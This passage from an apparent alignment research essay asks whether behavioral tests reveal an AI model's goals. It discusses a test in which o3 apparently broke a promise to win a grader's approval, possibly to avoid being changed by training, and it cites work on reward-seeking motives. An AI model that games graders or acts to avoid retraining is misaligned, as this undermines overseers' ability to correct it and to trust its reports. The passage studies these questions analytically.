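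Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem is also about behavior. It guarantees good results in every maze the adversary could have chosen, but a mouse could get those results by wanting cheese or by following a huge table of correct moves.

The belief test comes closest to identifying a goal. If its assumptions hold, the late version of o3 wasn't simply trying to do what the leadership wanted. But it may have valued the grader's approval for its own sake, or sought approval to avoid being changed by further training. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these two motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so, and that their risks differ.

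The test also doesn't show how hard the model was optimizing. Keeping the promise meant failing the task, so a satisficer that wanted a passing grade and a maximizer that wanted the highest grade could both have broken the promise. Experimenters could teach one copy of the model that the grader gives extra marks for work beyond a pass, and another that it doesn't. If the first copy did more work, that would be evidence that it wanted a higher grade. If both stopped at a pass, they might be satisficers or maximizers that cared only about passing.

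In *BioBlue*, the experimenters told the models which rewards they had chosen, but the models may not have adopted those rewards as goals. Comparing performance with one quantity and with two therefore doesn't identify a model's goal or its planner. The comparison does help predict behavior, because it shows that a model can keep one quantity within bounds for 100 steps and still fail when it has to control two.
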